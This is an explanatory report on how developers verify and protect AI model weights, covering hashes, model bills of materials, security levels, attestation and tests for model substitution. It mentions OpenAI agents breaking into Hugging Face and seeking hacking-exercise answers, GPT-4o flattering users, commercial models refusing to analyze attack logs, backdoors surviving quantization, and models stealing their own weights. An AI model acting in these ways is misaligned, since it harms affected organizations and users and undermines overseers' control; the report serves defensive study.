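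Testers who have the files can compute the hash themselves, without special hardware, and print it in their report. Testers who reach the model only through the developer's servers must rely on the developer to tell them which weights they are testing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an audit trail, in effect version control with signatures, to show that the deployed model is the one that testers evaluated. It estimates that the hardware needed to confirm that hashes match at training, evaluation and deployment is one to four years away.

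*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model on offer was the one in its safety documents. DeepSeek, for example, has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind that name several times. Seven of the companies published numerical safety results, and all nine offered dated or numbered version names, but only five documented a name that customers could use to stay on one fixed version.

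One person did the scoring, using public documents and ordinary customer access, and a co-author audited the evidence. The findings cover only what the companies disclose, and their internal records may be much better. Even a fixed model name is weaker than a hash, because customers have to trust the provider not to change the files behind it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together may have made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act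 on impulse.

The updated model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said its behavior felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company chose the good scores over the testers' impressions and released the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

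Hashes, signatures and a second approver would not have stopped this release, because OpenAI shipped the model it intended to ship. It could go back only because it had kept the earlier version usable. The case also suggests that a version record should include test results for the combined model, since good results for each ingredient did not carry over. The record should also include testers' objections as well as their scores, so that whoever approves the release has to overrule them explicitly. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when the only evidence is testers' judgment.

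Sunday's fix changed the model's behavior without changing its weights, so a record that tracks only weight hashes would not have shown it. Abraham and Bucknall want changes to such surrounding components to count too, and propose that a developer should have to disclose a change, or test again, when it alters the model's capabilities, shifts its behavior or replaces certain components. A rule based on hashes is easier to check, because a hash either matches or doesn't, while someone has to judge how large a shift in behavior counts. A developer could make hashes catch more of these changes by putting the system prompt in a file and hashing it with the other files. OpenAI also admitted that it had not proactively announced the update and that its release notes had too little detail, and the name ChatGPT users saw, GPT-4o, stayed the same throughout the episode.

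### Model bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so a company that learns of a flaw in one component can find which of its programs use that component. A model bill of materials (model BOM) similarly lists a model's parent, data sets and tests. It covers much of what belongs in a version record, in a form that a company can share. Two general software formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have versions for AI.

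The European specification *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (ETSI TS 104 033, 2026) recommends that the computers used for AI offer a model bill of materials (BOM) service. The training software gives the platform information such as the parent model, the training data, the servers, the test scores and the organization that ran the tests. The platform hashes or signs this information with a key that it protects, and returns a proof that an investigator can check later.

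In ETSI's specifications, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The BOM service is only recommended, so a platform can conform without it. A platform that offers it "shall" provide a way to submit information, protect the key and return the proof. Every platform that trains models "shall" be able to recover an interrupted training run, but it need not record which data and parent the run used.

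ETSI also leaves the format of the proof and the structure of each entry to future standards, and acknowledges that the format needs more work before model BOMs can be widely used. For now, two conforming platforms might be unable to read each other's records. An assessor could confirm that the service exists and verify its proofs, but would have no standard for judging whether a record was complete.

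Attackers could also use a detailed BOM to plan an attack on a particular model. ETSI suggests dividing the entries into public and private ones, with strict access controls on the private ones. A frontier developer that treats its training data as a trade secret would probably make most entries private, so an inspector would need special access to read them.

### A 2026 proposal to the IETF

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to each answer a model gives. Sharif, of the London company CyberSecAI, submitted it in March 2026 as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft is not an IETF standard, and it expired on 2 October 2026.

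The chain has records for the training data, the weights, an optional quantized version, the deployment and the individual answer. Each record contains the hash of the one before it. For the training data, the developer hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. The developer can later prove that a particular document was in the collection by revealing only the hashes on the path to the top. In Sharif's sample record, which has 15 million documents, the path is 24 hashes long and takes up less than a kilobyte. The developer can't use this method to prove that a document was absent.

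The record for a quantized model lists the parent's hash, the conversion tool and the rounding errors for each layer. Unusually large errors in one layer may mean that someone tampered with it. But the errors will look normal if an attacker prepares the original weights so that ordinary rounding brings out bad behavior. Sharif cites research on models that behave well at full precision and badly after quantization, so the developer has to test the quantized file itself.

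The draft's record for the weights refers to a record of training data but has no field for a parent model, so it could not show that version B in the earlier example came from version A. It also has no fields for safety test results or approvers. Only the developer's signature links the data to the weights. A developer could register 15 million documents, train on 16 million and sign the record anyway, and an outsider would have to repeat the training run to find out.

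## Storing weights: protection against theft and tampering

Hashes and version records help a developer detect changes to a model's weights, but they can't prevent those changes or reveal a theft, because copying leaves the original unaltered. To prevent theft and tampering, the developer has to control which people and programs can access the weights. How strict these controls need to be depends on who might try to steal or alter the weights.

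### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, May 2024) proposes five security levels for protecting weights. Each level corresponds to a type of attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs with little money or time |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
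| SL3 | Organized criminals and company insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies |

The measures range from off-the-shelf security products at SL1 to isolated networks at SL5. RAND (2024) identified 38 kinds of attack, from tricking an employee to a military takeover, and estimated each type of attacker's chance of carrying them out. For example, it gave amateurs less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software around a model, and the most capable states more than an 80 percent chance. The estimates are judgments, since there are no confirmed thefts to count.

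RAND did not intend the levels as requirements or as part of a compliance regime. It has since extended the scale from weights to research secrets, and calls that version descriptive rather than prescriptive. A developer or government still has to decide which level a model needs.

The 2024 scale also concentrates on theft. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo explained that the work focused specifically on the confidentiality of weights. This supports Banerjee and Aarne's complaint that integrity has no comparable scale, although many measures against theft also protect against sabotage.

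### Access limits and encryption

In 2024 RAND listed several measures that developers should take first, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, authorizing fewer people to use the weights, and hiring outsiders to attempt a break-in. It judged that none of these measures was then in wide use but that developers could adopt all of them within a year.

Weights are harder to steal when fewer people can copy them. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1 percent chance each year of taking over any given employee's account. If 500 employees can copy the weights, the attacker has a 99 percent chance of taking over at least one of their accounts in a year. If only 20 can, the chance is 18 percent. If the developer also requires two people to approve every copy, the attacker needs two accounts, and the chance falls to about 2 percent for the group of 20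 but only to 96 percent for the group of 500. A two-person rule is therefore most useful after the developer has cut the number of people with access. The calculation assumes that takeovers are independent, and an intelligence service that picked its targets would do better.

Encryption protects copies that leave the developer's control, such as a stolen backup disk, because a thief can't read them without the secret key. The key is typically only 256 bits long, short enough to copy onto a piece of paper, so the developer has to guard it at least as carefully as the weights. It can keep the key in a hardware device that never reveals it, or release it only to machines that prove they are running approved software. Encryption in storage doesn't protect a model while it is running, because processors normally need the weights in readable form.

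Encrypted files can also be vulnerable to tampering. Some common methods compare each bit of the file with a secret bit generated from the key, and store a 1 if the two differ and a 0 if they match. An intruder who flips a stored bit also flips that bit in the decrypted weights, without learning its value. Authenticated encryption prevents this by adding a tag computed from the data and the key, so that decryption fails if anything has changed. But the tag on an old version stays valid, like a signature, so the developer still has to check the decrypted files against the manifest of the approved version.

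### RAND's controls for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls, or individual security requirements, for one level of the scale. RAND adapted them from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. They address 31 highly feasible kinds of attack. RAND expects a developer to introduce them gradually over 6 to 12 months, which means about five to ten a week, a hard pace for a company starting from nothing. Frontier developers probably have a head start, since RAND notes in its work on research secrets that the lower levels align closely with good industry practice.

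Controls in the NIST catalogue often contain blanks for each organization to fill in. Control SC-28, for example, requires an organization to protect the confidentiality, the integrity or both of whatever stored information it specifies. A company could choose confidentiality, specify its customer records, and satisfy the control while leaving its weights unprotected. An overlay, which is a document that adapts controls for a particular use, could fill in these blanks in advance by requiring both protections for every copy of the weights, including checkpoints and backups.

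Three other controls in the catalogue bear directly on weights:

- AC-3(2) requires two authorized people to approve certain actions. The organization decides which actions, and for weights these could include copying, replacing or deleting a model.
- CM-7(5) prohibits all software that is not on an approved list.
- SC-7(10) requires the organization to prevent data from leaving without permission, and to test its defenses by attempting to remove data. The organization decides how often.

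A developer could satisfy all three on paper by filling in the blanks with lenient values, such as testing its defenses once every ten years, so an overlay is useful only if it fills in the important blanks itself.

The leading companies may not have reached SL3 yet. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately commented. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both companies below SL3. Whether they meet SL3 matters less than it seems, because even a company that fully met it would not be ready for a determined state.

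### The draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to stop such a state. Version 0.1, published in March 2026, was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from frontier developers. The attacker it describes is equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who work for years with up to $1 billion and the support of a state.

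The draft is an overlay on the same NIST catalogue and has 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chains. It has far fewer controls than RAND's SL3 report because it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and chips with new security features. A developer would also need most of the controls that governments already require for highly sensitive systems. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding to.

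**Weight enclaves.** Under the draft, a developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. That network would contain one or more weight enclaves, and only machines inside an enclave could read the weights of protected models. Staff would train, fine-tune and run those models there. Other research, including experiments that AI models write and run, would take place in the surrounding network. Each enclave would have to fit in a single facility, and the developer could not link enclaves by network.

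**Signed code.** Programs would need testing, approval and a signature before they could run in an enclave, and the AI chips would check the signature. Researchers could not type in code and run it immediately, as they usually do. An attacker might still run approved programs in a harmful order. For example, one program might copy weights into a shared area of memory, and another might write that area to a log. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip enforce an approved sequence, or combining small operations into larger programs that staff have checked as a whole. They acknowledge that current commercial chips have no mechanism to prevent such attacks.

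**Two-person rules.** Two people would have to authorize each operation on the weights, and at least one would have to be a custodian from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The developer could enforce this by splitting a key between them. To split the four-bit key 1011, for example, a computer picks a random share for the first person, say 0110, and gives the second person 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the first share differ. Neither share alone reveals anything about the key, but writing a 1 wherever the two shares differ, and a 0 elsewhere, restores it. At least two authorized people would also have to be present at all times in the areas that house the network. Those areas would have no ordinary windows, and shielding on the enclave's server racks would cut radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

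Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. Some of their controls serve only secrecy.

| Measure in the draft | Protects secrecy | Protects integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on outbound data | Yes | No |
| Shielding against radio emissions | Yes | No |
| Two-person approval | Yes | Yes |
| Approved and signed code | Yes | Yes, against hostile programs |
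| Encryption between chips and between sites | Yes | Yes, while data is moving |
| Checks on the chips' built-in software | Yes | Yes, indirectly |
| Screening of outside data for planted attacks | Partly | Yes, during training |

None of the 43 controls requires a developer to hash its stored weights and compare them with the approved version before loading. The signature checks apply to software, and the encryption controls detect changes to data in transit. The government baselines that the draft builds on include general integrity checks, which a developer could extend to weights, but a standard written for weights should require this explicitly.

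Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help. They don't know whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data planted by a skilled attacker, or whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state. Their draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, though they question the value of that certification. They regard AI models that try to steal their own weights as a kind of insider threat, but leave specific defenses to later versions.

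### Limits on outbound data

Weights are much larger than the text a model produces, so a developer can limit how fast data leaves the enclave without stopping the model's answers. The time a thief needs is the size of the files in bits divided by the speed of the connection. The 2-terabyte model has 16 trillion bits, so copying it out takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, and about 185 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) a second.

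| Files | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| 4-bit version, 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| 2-bit version, 250 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 23 days |
| Small model, 10 gigabytes | 80 seconds | 22 hours |

A thief who can quantize the model before sending it out can therefore steal it much faster, but gets a worse model. Outsiders have already quantized Mistral Large 4. Allowing only approved code to run in the enclave makes it harder for a thief to quantize the model there, but the developer's own quantized files are just as exposed. The limit should therefore be based on the smallest useful version of the model. It also has to apply to all connections combined, because a thief using ten connections at 1 megabit per second each would need only 18.5 days to steal the full model.

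Thieves can also copy the weights slowly to avoid notice. Under a limit of 1 gigabit a second, a thief using 1 percent of the capacity would have the full model in 18.5 days, and the extra traffic might look like ordinary variation. Under a limit of 1 megabit a second, copying the model at 1 percent of capacity would take about 50 years. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it slows a theft even if nobody detects it.

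Such a low limit is hard to combine with a popular public service. If a token takes about 4 bytes and each user receives 30 tokens a second, a million simultaneous users need about 960 megabits a second. A limit of 1 megabit a second would serve only about 1,000. The SL5 draft avoids this problem because it covers training and internal use, with no public access. Even so, it suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from answers before they leave the enclave, to save bandwidth. Thiergart and colleagues leave each company to choose a limit that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", and list the right threshold as an open question.

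Bandwidth limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, and they don't prevent tampering. A backdoor that altered the same share of the weights as BadEngram, 0.02 percent, would change only 400 megabytes of the 2-terabyte model, which an intruder could send in over a 1-megabit-per-second connection in 53 minutes. An intruder who could compute the changes on the developer's own machines might not need to send anything.

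Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced limits on outbound traffic as part of ASL-3, a level on its own safety scale, separate from RAND's SL3. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The limits were not yet as low as the company wanted, but it expected eventually to make it very difficult to steal weights before being detected, even for an attacker who had already compromised much of its network. It also found that setting the limits forced it to learn how data left its systems, which improved its ability to detect intruders. In its longer report on ASL-3, Anthropic also lists two-party authorization, controls on changes and restrictions on the software on employees' computers, all aimed at non-state attackers.

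### What protection costs

Security requirements can interrupt research, as they did at OpenAI in 2026. The company tightened security after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July and as it prepared Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI added protection and encryption for Astra's weights and paused any work on the model that didn't meet the new requirements.

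OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this pause lasted two weeks and that the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Meeting the new standards required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays. Extra monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company had cut entire research clusters off from the internet by November. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

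OpenAI took these steps mainly to contain its own models, and its figures combine the costs of isolation, monitoring and alignment work, so they don't measure the cost of SL5. The steps do show that a leading company will accept delays and work without a live internet connection when it considers the danger serious enough.

The SL5 rules would be especially burdensome for a developer that trains one model across several sites. Suppose a run takes 100,000 steps in 100 days, or one step every 86 seconds. If two sites each send the other 2 terabytes of gradients at every step, each has to send about 185 gigabits a second. Even if they compressed the gradients a hundredfold, each would have to send nearly 2 gigabits a second, far above a limit that would protect the weights. Under the draft, they would have to send encrypted drives instead. With one delivery a day, the sites would combine their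 work 100 times during the run instead of 100,000. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, and accept that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules.

A finished model is easier to protect. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities that only run trained models, using links that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. RAND believes developers could build them today with proven technology. Because these facilities have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that updates its public model every few weeks would find them very hard to use.

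### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the intrusion to 9–13 July and counts about 17,600 recorded actions. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not yet know which model was behind the attack.

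Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The company found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names suggested that they contained hacking exercises and solutions. The agents also read operational records of search queries. No other hosted models or datasets were affected.

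Investigators found no altered weights, but the kind of evidence matters. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face stated that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models and had "verified clean" its own software packages. It had checked the packages themselves, but for the models it described an analysis of activity logs. AI agents examined more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the intruder had touched. Commercial models refused to analyze the logs because they were full of attack commands, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. It also brought in outside forensic specialists. OpenAI (2026) worked with advisers including CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its own account of what its models had done on both companies' networks.

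Tampering with the hosted weights is unlikely, given that two companies and outside specialists investigated. But logs contain only what the monitoring systems recorded, and skilled intruders sometimes delete or alter them. The agents also seem to have been looking for the answers to hacking exercises. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well hosted weights would withstand an intruder trying to change them.

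Hashes would have provided a more direct check. If a hub keeps the hash of every hosted file on a separate system that an intruder can't reach, it can rehash the files after a break-in and compare the results. Doing this for every model would take a long time, but the hub could start with the most downloaded. Publishers that signed their models could also download them and check them against their own manifests, without relying on the hub's investigation.

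## Checking which weights are running

A developer can check every stored file against its manifest and still serve different weights. An intruder or an operator may have swapped the files on one server, or a memory error may have changed the weights after they loaded. Servers often split the weights among several processors or convert them to another number format, and run them with software that engineers keep updating. If that software is faulty, it can produce bad answers from intact weights.

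### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three overlapping software faults that degraded the company's Claude models in August and September 2025. From 5 August, Anthropic sent some requests for Sonnet 4, at first 0.8 percent, to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic among servers, and 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers in the worst hour of 31 August.

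On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips, and some models began putting Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. At about the same time, the company deployed new code for choosing the next token. This code exposed a flaw in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, and the flaw sometimes removed the most probable token from the options.

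Anthropic says these faults were the only cause and that it never lowers quality because of demand. If that is true, a hash check would probably have passed on every server. During the routing fault, the check would have confirmed that each server held an approved model, but not that a request had reached the right server.

Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. It finished rolling out the routing fix in mid-September. Its benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chips, and the symptoms differed between them. It has since promised to run quality tests continuously on live servers.

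### Hashing at load and in memory

A server can repeat the manifest check as it loads the files. The program has to hash the same bytes that it passes to the processors, because someone could swap a file between two reads from disk.

Weights don't change while a model is answering requests, so the server can also hash them in memory at intervals. Suppose eight processors each hold 250 gigabytes of a 2-terabyte model and can hash 2 gigabytes a second. A full pass takes 125 seconds, or about 3.5 percent of the processors' time if repeated hourly. An intruder who knew the schedule could restore the original weights just before each pass. To prevent this, the server could check a random 1 percent of the model every minute. If an intruder had altered one of the model's 2,000 parts, the server would have a 45 percent chance of finding the change within an hour and would almost certainly find it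 within a day.

The weights in memory rarely match the files byte for byte, because the loading software splits and rearranges the tables. The developer therefore needs a second list of hashes, made from a copy it loaded in the same layout on a trusted machine.

Some operators also quantize a model themselves, starting from the signed original. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that honest conversions in different software environments produce different files. A checker who repeats the conversion therefore can't expect the hashes to match and has to tolerate small differences, which can hide an attacker's changes. A rule loose enough to accept all the honest versions in the experiments still caught every model in which the researchers had altered at least 0.2 percent of the weights. But the BadEngram backdoor altered only a tenth of that share, so it might well pass. Operators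 can avoid the problem by loading a quantized file that the developer has made, tested and signed.

All these checks run on the server, so a dishonest operator or an intruder who controls the server can replace the checking program with one that always reports the expected hash.

### Attestation

Attestation instead relies on a chip to sign a statement about what it has loaded. It is part of confidential computing, a set of technologies in which the processor runs a program inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation, which protects the data even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. A paper on confidential inference that Anthropic published explains why a model's owner and its customer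 might both want this. The owner can hide the weights and the customer can hide its questions and answers, without either having to trust the other.

A typical check works like this:

1. As the server starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software that it loads. It keeps one running value, and for each new piece it hashes the old value together with the hash of the new piece. The final value, called a measurement, changes if anyone alters a piece or loads the pieces in a different order.
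2. A verifier on another machine sends a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The chip signs the measurement, its firmware version and the random number with a private key that the manufacturer built in. The random number shows that the report is fresh and not a copy of yesterday's.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, looks for the measurement on a list of approved ones, and rejects firmware older than a set version.
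5. If everything matches, a separate service releases the key that decrypts the weights. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* tells companies to withhold the key if attestation fails.

These steps measure the software but not the weights. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) propose a way to cover the weights too. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, and two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary, published the draft for comment in May 2026. Spina and colleagues consider hashing files of more than 100 gigabytes at startup too slow, so they rely on the tag from authenticated encryption, which the server checks anyway as it decrypts the weights. They also recommend recording the resulting hash as evidence, which is essential because the tag on an old version stays valid. If the approved software also loads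 only what is on the manifest, a valid attestation covers both the software and the weights.

A large model runs on several graphics processors, and each one has to produce its own report. Spina and colleagues reject the whole machine if any processor fails the check. They also derive the random number for the graphics processors from the same inputs as the one for the main processor, so an operator can't substitute a good report from another machine.

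Most operators check a server only when it starts, so an intruder who breaks in later goes unnoticed. Spina and colleagues propose repeating some checks, every 60 seconds by default. The repeated checks look for changes to the core of the operating system, new programs and unexpected outgoing connections. They don't hash the weights in memory, so a developer that wanted this would have to add it. Spina and colleagues concede that a skilled attacker who stays within the expected pattern of activity will not set off an alarm.

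Customers can use attestation too, if the server ties its report to the key for their encrypted connection. This shows them that they are talking to the machine that passed the check. But some reports go through a verification service run by the cloud company or the chip maker, and a customer who uses one is trusting that company's staff as well as the chip. This matters most when the customer is worried about the cloud company itself.

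Attestation would not have prevented Anthropic's faults, because Anthropic had deployed the faulty code on purpose and its measurement would have been on the approved list.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

Some customers want to run a developer's secret model in their own data centers, where only a contract stops them from copying the weights. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest to address this problem. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, describes the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

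The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved serving software and hardware evidence. The developer and a custodian, who runs the service that releases the decryption key, sign it. The customer's server goes through an attestation check like the one above and includes a temporary public key in its report. The custodian's service encrypts the decryption key so only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Someone who forwarded another machine's valid report would receive a key they couldn't use.

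The server also has to renew its permission regularly. If it doesn't, it must stop serving the model and erase its key. Siddique points out that the reference code can't prove that a real machine has erased its memory. He also warns that the approved software may contain a way to export the weights, which attestation would not prevent anyone from using.

OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in two companies' clouds. But Help Net Security found that the public demonstration runs the custodian and the server as one ordinary program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the public test suite's four levels pass, but they also use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of graphics processors, where a large model would hold its weights.

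A pass therefore shows that the code follows its own rules, but not that real chips will keep the weights secret. In Siddique's run, for example, the code released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. A developer would need to test the exact machines its customer plans to use, and an outside assessor should ask for the results of that test instead of the 91 passes.

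### How attestation fails

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists attacks that confidential computing does not stop, including physical attacks, side channels (leaks through signals such as timing or power use), flaws in the program that runs the model, and a corrupt or hacked administrator of the service that releases keys. Confidential computing is meant to protect against people with ordinary privileged access, such as a host administrator who tries to read memory or copy weights from a disk. The platform's operator can still switch the machine off.

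Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on these chips, and OPAQUE refers to that work but does not claim to have solved the problem. Whoever owns the machine has the most time to try such attacks. A customer that runs a developer's secret model in its own building could take a server apart over several months. A developer trying to deceive an inspector would have the same advantage, so attestation is weakest when an inspector most needs it, unless someone else guards the hardware or can detect tampering.

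An attacker who extracts a chip's private key can sign false reports for any machine. The manufacturer can revoke the chip's certificate, but only after someone discovers the theft, and the revocation protects only verifiers that check for it.

Approved lists also go out of date. Anthropic deployed new code or settings on both 25 and 26 August 2025, and with attestation, changes like these can require a new entry. If new entries are added late, good servers fail the check and staff will be tempted to rush approvals. If nobody removes old entries, an attacker can start a server with an old version that has a publicly known flaw, and it will pass. Each entry should therefore have an expiry date, and adding an entry should take two people, because whoever controls the list decides which software can read the weights.

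### Testing the answers

Most customers can't see the server, so they have to judge which model is running from its answers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They found 17 of these services in use in 187 research papers, and tested 24 models offered by three of them. For 11 of the 24 (46 percent), the answers did not match the fingerprint of the advertised model. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash got about 84 percent right through the official service and about 37 percent through the resellers. The researchers caution that a fingerprint can support but not prove a conclusion about which model is running. They tested only three resellers, so their results are not evidence that developers substitute models on their own services.

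*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test for customers who can get answers from a trusted copy of the model. The test measures how often two answers to the same prompt agree. If the true model answers "cat" 80 percent of the time and "dog" 20 percent, two of its answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from a substitute that picks each word half the time agree with probability 0.50, as do one answer from the substitute and one from the true model. The test adds the agreement rates within each model and subtracts twice the rate between them, which gives 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. Identical models would score zero. For longer answers, the test counts the positions where both have the same token.

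Chance produces small differences, so the tester sets a threshold that two samples from the same model would exceed only 5 percent of the time. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test caught altered models, such as quantized ones, a median of 77.4 percent of the time. In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied a stricter version, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, to 31 services that nine companies offered for Meta's Llama models. They flagged 11 of the services, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a member of the team, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed, though the team says it shared nothing with any provider before publication.

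A service that the test flags may still be running the right weights with different settings. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found large differences between copies of the same model even at a reputable provider, and concluded that the test is not fully reliable. On smaller models, its detection rate for quantization was usually only about 5 percent, no better than the false-alarm rate that Gao and colleagues allowed.

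A provider can also make detection harder by replacing the model for only a fraction of requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this. The tester runs the advertised model on their own machines and measures each answer's surprise, meaning how improbable the answer is under that model. If an answer's expected total surprise is 45, with a standard deviation of 4, and the actual total is 60, the answer is 3.75 standard deviations too surprising. Honest providers use different settings, such as how much randomness to allow, and these tend to shift all the answers together, so the test first adjusts for that shift. It then counts the answers that are still more than 3 standard deviations too surprising, and raises an alarm only if there are more than 5 to 8 out of 200, depending on the set-up.

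The researchers tested it on 26 services that appeared honest, then mixed in real answers from a cheaper or older relative of each model. The table gives the share of 200-request audits that raised an alarm.

| Advertised model and length of answers | Honest services (highest rate) | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 30 tokens | 3.5% | 9% | 33% | 73% |
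| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 400 tokens | 0.2% | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-31B, up to 30 tokens | 0.3% | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, up to 400 tokens | 6.9% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

In the same conditions, with short answers and 10 percent of them replaced, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test detected nothing. Mei and colleagues still had trouble with closely related models. When they took the older Qwen model's long answers from its developer's own platform, their test almost never detected them. It also passed nearly all the services that use 4-bit weights when the answers were short. In 79 to 99 percent of audits, it flagged a service that openly adds its own instructions to every request, although those instructions alone could explain the difference.

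The test requires the advertised model's weights, so customers can use it on open-weight models such as Qwen and Gemma but not on closed ones such as Claude. A provider might also recognize test prompts and send them to the genuine model, though prompts that look ordinary are harder to recognize.

In principle, a provider could prove mathematically that it had run the right model. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the best-known methods are still far too slow, and proving one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. The paper proposes a check that needs less computation but depends on sharing the random seed, the number that determines every random choice the software makes.

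Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. For example, if two candidates score 2.0 and 1.8 and their random numbers are 0.1 and 0.5, the totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so the provider should return the second candidate. The tester can recompute the random numbers from the seed, and records a gap of 0.2 if the provider returns the first candidate instead. Even an honest provider sometimes returns a different token because of rounding differences, but more than 98 percent of tokens match, so the average gap stays small. With false alarms held to 1 percent, the test detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory at 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

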